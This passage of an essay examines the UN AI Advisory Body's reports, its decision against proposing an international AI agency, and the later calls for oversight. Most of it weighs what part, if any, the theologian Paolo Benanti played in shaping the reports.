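One reason was political. The members wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The other reason was that AI differs from nuclear technology. The IAEA helps countries with peaceful nuclear energy in return for guarantees that they will not use it for weapons. Inspectors can check that countries keep these guarantees because nuclear energy depends on specific materials, which states largely control, and because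 nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. The members expected none of these conditions to apply to AI weapons.

They also gave the best argument against their own position, writing that AI is so fast and opaque that a response may come too late if the world waits for a threat to emerge. They suggested some possible triggers for creating an agency: the prospect of AI that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person or organisation, and signs of "superintelligence". Until then, the scientific panel could study the question and the policy dialogue could share reports of incidents. But member states would decide whether to act, and their reluctance was one of the reasons for not proposing an agency.

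By September 2026 the first of those triggers no longer seemed unlikely. Stokel-Walker reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on AI developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea.

Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy who also sat on the advisory body, presents the lighter institutions as a start, calling the Panel and the Dialogue "building blocks of a new architecture of technology governance" in the Digital Cooperation Fund report. States would have to go on to build something stronger for that to be a fair answer to people who wanted an agency. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the UN could not formally review them, and perhaps give them "more teeth", until 2027 or 2028.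 He thought any larger role for the UN would depend on convincing the United States, and he called that "an extremely uphill task".

Nighat Dad, another member of the advisory body, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and the governments that host them controlled the brakes on AI. If she is right, an agency in 2024 would have had the same weakness as the Panel and the Dialogue, since it could have inspected the leading laboratories only with those governments' consent. The argument for proposing one anyway is that the proposal would have given those governments a definite plan to consider before the danger grew.

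Guterres moved closer to that position on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He urged member states to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). These are some of the harder functions the advisory body listed in 2023 and set aside in 2024.

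Secretary-General António Guterres called for a framework, which could mean anything from a treaty with inspectors to voluntary commitments. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to find out which kind governments will accept.

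## What can be known of Benanti's part in the reports

The advisory body's members did not sign individual passages, so nobody can look up which ones Benanti wrote, if any. Both reports contain the majority-consensus notice, which also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous. Neither report records votes or dissenting opinions, so a reader cannot tell whether Benanti was in the majority on any given question.

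The members also drew on many consultations, and for that reason they wrote in the United Nations final report that it "has many authors". An idea that sounds like Benanti's might have come from one of the other 38 members, from the secretariat, from a written submission or from an expert at a workshop.

### Working groups and consultations

An annex to the United Nations interim report lists five working groups, which dealt with opportunities, risks, making different governance efforts compatible, alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. It also lists ten themes that cut across the groups, including ethics, culture and the future of work. The group on norms and values would have suited Benanti, a moral theologian, but the annex does not show who belonged to which group. Other members could also have worked on ethics, among them the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem.

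The annexes to the final report don't show what Benanti did either. The membership list gives titles only to the two co-chairs and two co-rapporteurs. The terms of reference also provided for an executive committee, but the list does not show who sat on it, so Benanti may have been a member. Another annex gives the dates and regions of the 2024 consultations, but not the members who attended. One was a G7 meeting on AI in Trento, Italy, on 15 March. As an Italian, Benanti would have been a natural choice to attend, but that is a guess.

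The best lead on Benanti's part is a "faith-based" session on 1 May 2024, one of the body's "deep dives" with outside experts. The members had not included religion among the eight additional topics in their interim report. However, the day after the body's launch, the RenAIssance Foundation had mentioned plans to consult faith-based organisations, along with young people and investors. The idea therefore predates the members' main work, and Benanti did not have to persuade his colleagues of it later.

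Benanti would have been an obvious choice to lead the session on faith, but the annex gives only the session's subject and date. The session had little visible effect on the final report, which has boxes summarising what the members heard about children and about AI's effects on society, but none about faith.

One religious contribution is public in outline. In March 2024, AI and Faith, a group that promotes religious perspectives on AI, sent the body a written submission arguing that governments should hear from many faiths, and that these faiths should look for shared values rather than dwell on their metaphysical differences. This is close to the thinking behind the Rome Call, but it is not evidence of Benanti's work, because the group announced him as an adviser only after the final report came out. In the same announcement, the group welcomed the report's attention to diverse cultural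 and ethical perspectives but did not identify any passage that came from its submission.

### Benanti's account of the New York meeting

Benanti described the work in his interview with Pisa, given while he was in New York. A Portuguese reprint dates the original to 10 October 2023, more than two weeks before Guterres convened the body. That date must be wrong, because the two men discuss the deal on the EU AI Act, which negotiators reached in December. The body's members met in New York that same month.

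Pisa asked what advantage Europe had in regulating AI. Benanti answered that Europe had a very long tradition based on rights, so Europeans discussing fundamental human rights start from a basic agreement. He said people notice this at a level like the UN, where things Europeans take for granted do not exist. He also described the world as totally divided over how to regulate AI, and thought the European deal was a good result in those circumstances.

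He probably meant that the people around the table did not share European assumptions about what human rights require. He cannot have meant that the UN has no human rights texts, since it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. If the members' assumptions did differ, the reports show both agreement and its limits. The members made human rights law one of their five principles, and in the final report they wrote that human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance". But when they proposed a global framework for AI training data, they added that it would not create new data rights or prescribe how existing rights apply internationally.

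Benanti may have argued for the stronger language on rights, but he did not tell Pisa what he had argued for, who had disagreed or how the discussion had ended. The interview took place before either report came out, and Benanti told Pisa to expect the first on 30 December. His remarks therefore describe the mood of a meeting, not his opinion of a finished text.

### His views and the text compared

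One can also compare what Benanti has said in public with what the members wrote. The table covers eight subjects on which he has taken a position.

| Subject | What the members wrote | Compared with Benanti's position |
|---|---|---|
| Power and wealth | AI concentrates both on a global scale | Agrees, and also criticises the countries that host AI companies |
| Markets | Governance cannot be left to markets alone | Agrees |
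| Countries left out | 118 countries had joined none of seven AI initiatives | Goes further, with a count and proposed remedies |
| Human choice of ends | AI should not make decisions to kill | Weaker, with no general rule about who sets a machine's goals |
| Manipulation of opinion | Disinformation threatens democracy and social trust | Agrees on the danger, but proposes no "neurorights" |
| Data workers | Some AI relies on "cheap and exploitable labour" | Agrees in the interim report, milder in the final one |
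| Environmental cost | AI uses too much energy, water and minerals | Agrees |
| The EU AI Act | One of several existing initiatives | Weaker, with no endorsement |

The reports match Benanti's views most closely on corporate power. In the interim report, the members wrote that the world should not rely on "the benevolence of a handful of technology companies". In the final report, they warned that leaving governance to a few developers, or to the countries that host them, would impose AI on most people without giving them a say. Benanti likewise wants citizens to decide how much power algorithms should have.

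The remedies differ more. Benanti wants citizens to be able to look inside an algorithm. The members concentrated on giving poorer countries computing power, data and training, and left competition law to national and regional authorities. They came closest to his demand in a footnote to the final report, where they suggested people might debate a rule requiring AI systems to be transparent enough to trace their effects to a legally responsible party.

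The members were more critical of voluntary pledges than Benanti. Their final report said that compliance "rests on voluntarism" and that high-level rhetoric did not match the systems companies were building. This criticism applies equally to the Rome Call. The interim report had been more welcoming and suggested that companies make public promises to use AI for the greater good. It used the UN Global Compact, under which businesses make public commitments, as the model, although the Rome Call would have been an obvious example from AI itself.

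Neither the Rome Call nor the word "algor-ethics" appears in the interim report or in the main text of the final report. The Rome Call is absent partly because the members mostly surveyed governments' initiatives and technical standards. But they also examined some private efforts, including the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies. Benanti may have tried to have the Rome Call included and failed, or he may have thought it improper to promote his own project.

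The idea behind algor-ethics is easier to find in the reports than the word itself. Weeks after his appointment, Benanti was calling for a universal language of machine ethics. In the final report, the members complained that standards bodies had "no common language" for AI and that some standards had become disconnected from the values they were supposed to uphold. They noted that computer scientists and social scientists often interpret the same concept differently. Their proposed standards exchange would keep a register of agreed definitions, which engineers would need before they could build anything like algor-ethics.

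This parallel is the most interesting because Benanti made his call before either report came out. Still, anyone who has worked on technical standards could have made the same complaint. The members supported it with a count of existing standards and mentioned recent work by the OECD and the US standards institute, so they had sources other than Benanti.

The reports say much less about Benanti's argument that humans must choose the ends that machines pursue. In the interim report, the members wrote that good governance should lead to "human augmentation rather than human replacement or alienation", but they set aside the question of what it means to be human in a digital world as well beyond the body's scope. A theologian might have wanted to discuss that question at more length. The final report deals mainly with accountability. The members feared that fewer and fewer people would have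 to answer for the harm caused by their decisions to automate. They were firm in wanting a clear ban on weapons in which AI selects and attacks targets by itself.

On manipulation, the members shared Benanti's fear that AI could turn people against one another. They wrote in the final report that closed information systems, fed by personal data, might make societies more accepting of intolerance and violence. Their remedies were more practical than his. They wanted common ways to verify where content comes from, fast removal of harmful deepfakes, and binding commitments as well as voluntary ones. None of their seven recommendations would create the right not to be manipulated that he had asked for.

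The same part of the final report includes a rare mention of views held by only some members. They thought an AI trained on a person's own data and acting as that person's main link to the world could mark a turning point for human beings. They worried about addiction, isolation and loss of agency. Benanti could have been one of them, since he told *La Croix* that a virtual assistant might be a teenager's worst enemy. But he said so in mid-2024, after the members had consulted experts on AI's effects on society, so he may have taken the idea from those discussions.

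The same problem arises with data workers. The interim report mentioned exploitable labour in December 2023, and Benanti made his remark about workers in former colonies to the Associated Press the following month. The final report called for decent conditions for people who label data and moderate content, but did not use the word "exploitable". It was also less ambitious about the environment. The interim report had suggested new global standards for measuring AI's use of energy and water, while the final report mainly noted that few such standards existed.

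Benanti's enthusiasm for the EU AI Act does not appear in either report. The members treated the Act as one initiative among many, alongside Chinese rules and an American executive order, and wrote in the interim report that different regulatory approaches needed room to coexist. They also worried about "missed uses", the benefits people lose through too much caution, such as better schooling for children who have no good teachers. Benanti was more willing to accept delays for the sake of safety. But a global body could hardly have adopted one region's law as its model, and this body's terms of reference required it to respect regional prerogatives.

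### Why agreement is weak evidence of influence

Benanti agrees with much of the text, but many other people held the same views before the members began work. At the launch, Guterres warned that misuse of AI could erode public trust, divide societies and endanger democracy, the RenAIssance Foundation reported the next day. Benanti made a similar point about democratic cohesion to Vatican media almost seven weeks later. Most of the experts the body surveyed in 2024 were worried about disinformation and unequal control over AI, so the text would probably have covered both without Benanti.

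A better test is to look for ideas that were distinctively his before October 2023. The clearest examples are algor-ethics, a word he says he first used in 2018, and the Rome Call of 2020. Neither appears by name in the reports, which counts against the view that he shaped them around his own ideas. He may still have influenced them by improving arguments that others had started, persuading colleagues in private, or stopping them from writing something worse, but none of this would leave a recognisable phrase in the published text.

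Working papers could settle some of these questions. Successive drafts with members' comments would show whether a passage changed after Benanti objected to it. Minutes would also help, although there could be many, since the members met three times in person and held more than a hundred online discussions. Even a list of who belonged to each working group, or who spoke at the session on faith, would narrow the search.

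Other members' memories would also be valuable, especially those of the co-chairs and co-rapporteurs, who were well placed to follow the whole text. Benanti's own memories would be most convincing if he named a particular sentence or decision and a colleague confirmed his account. A general statement that he had defended human dignity would add little, because most of his colleagues could say the same.
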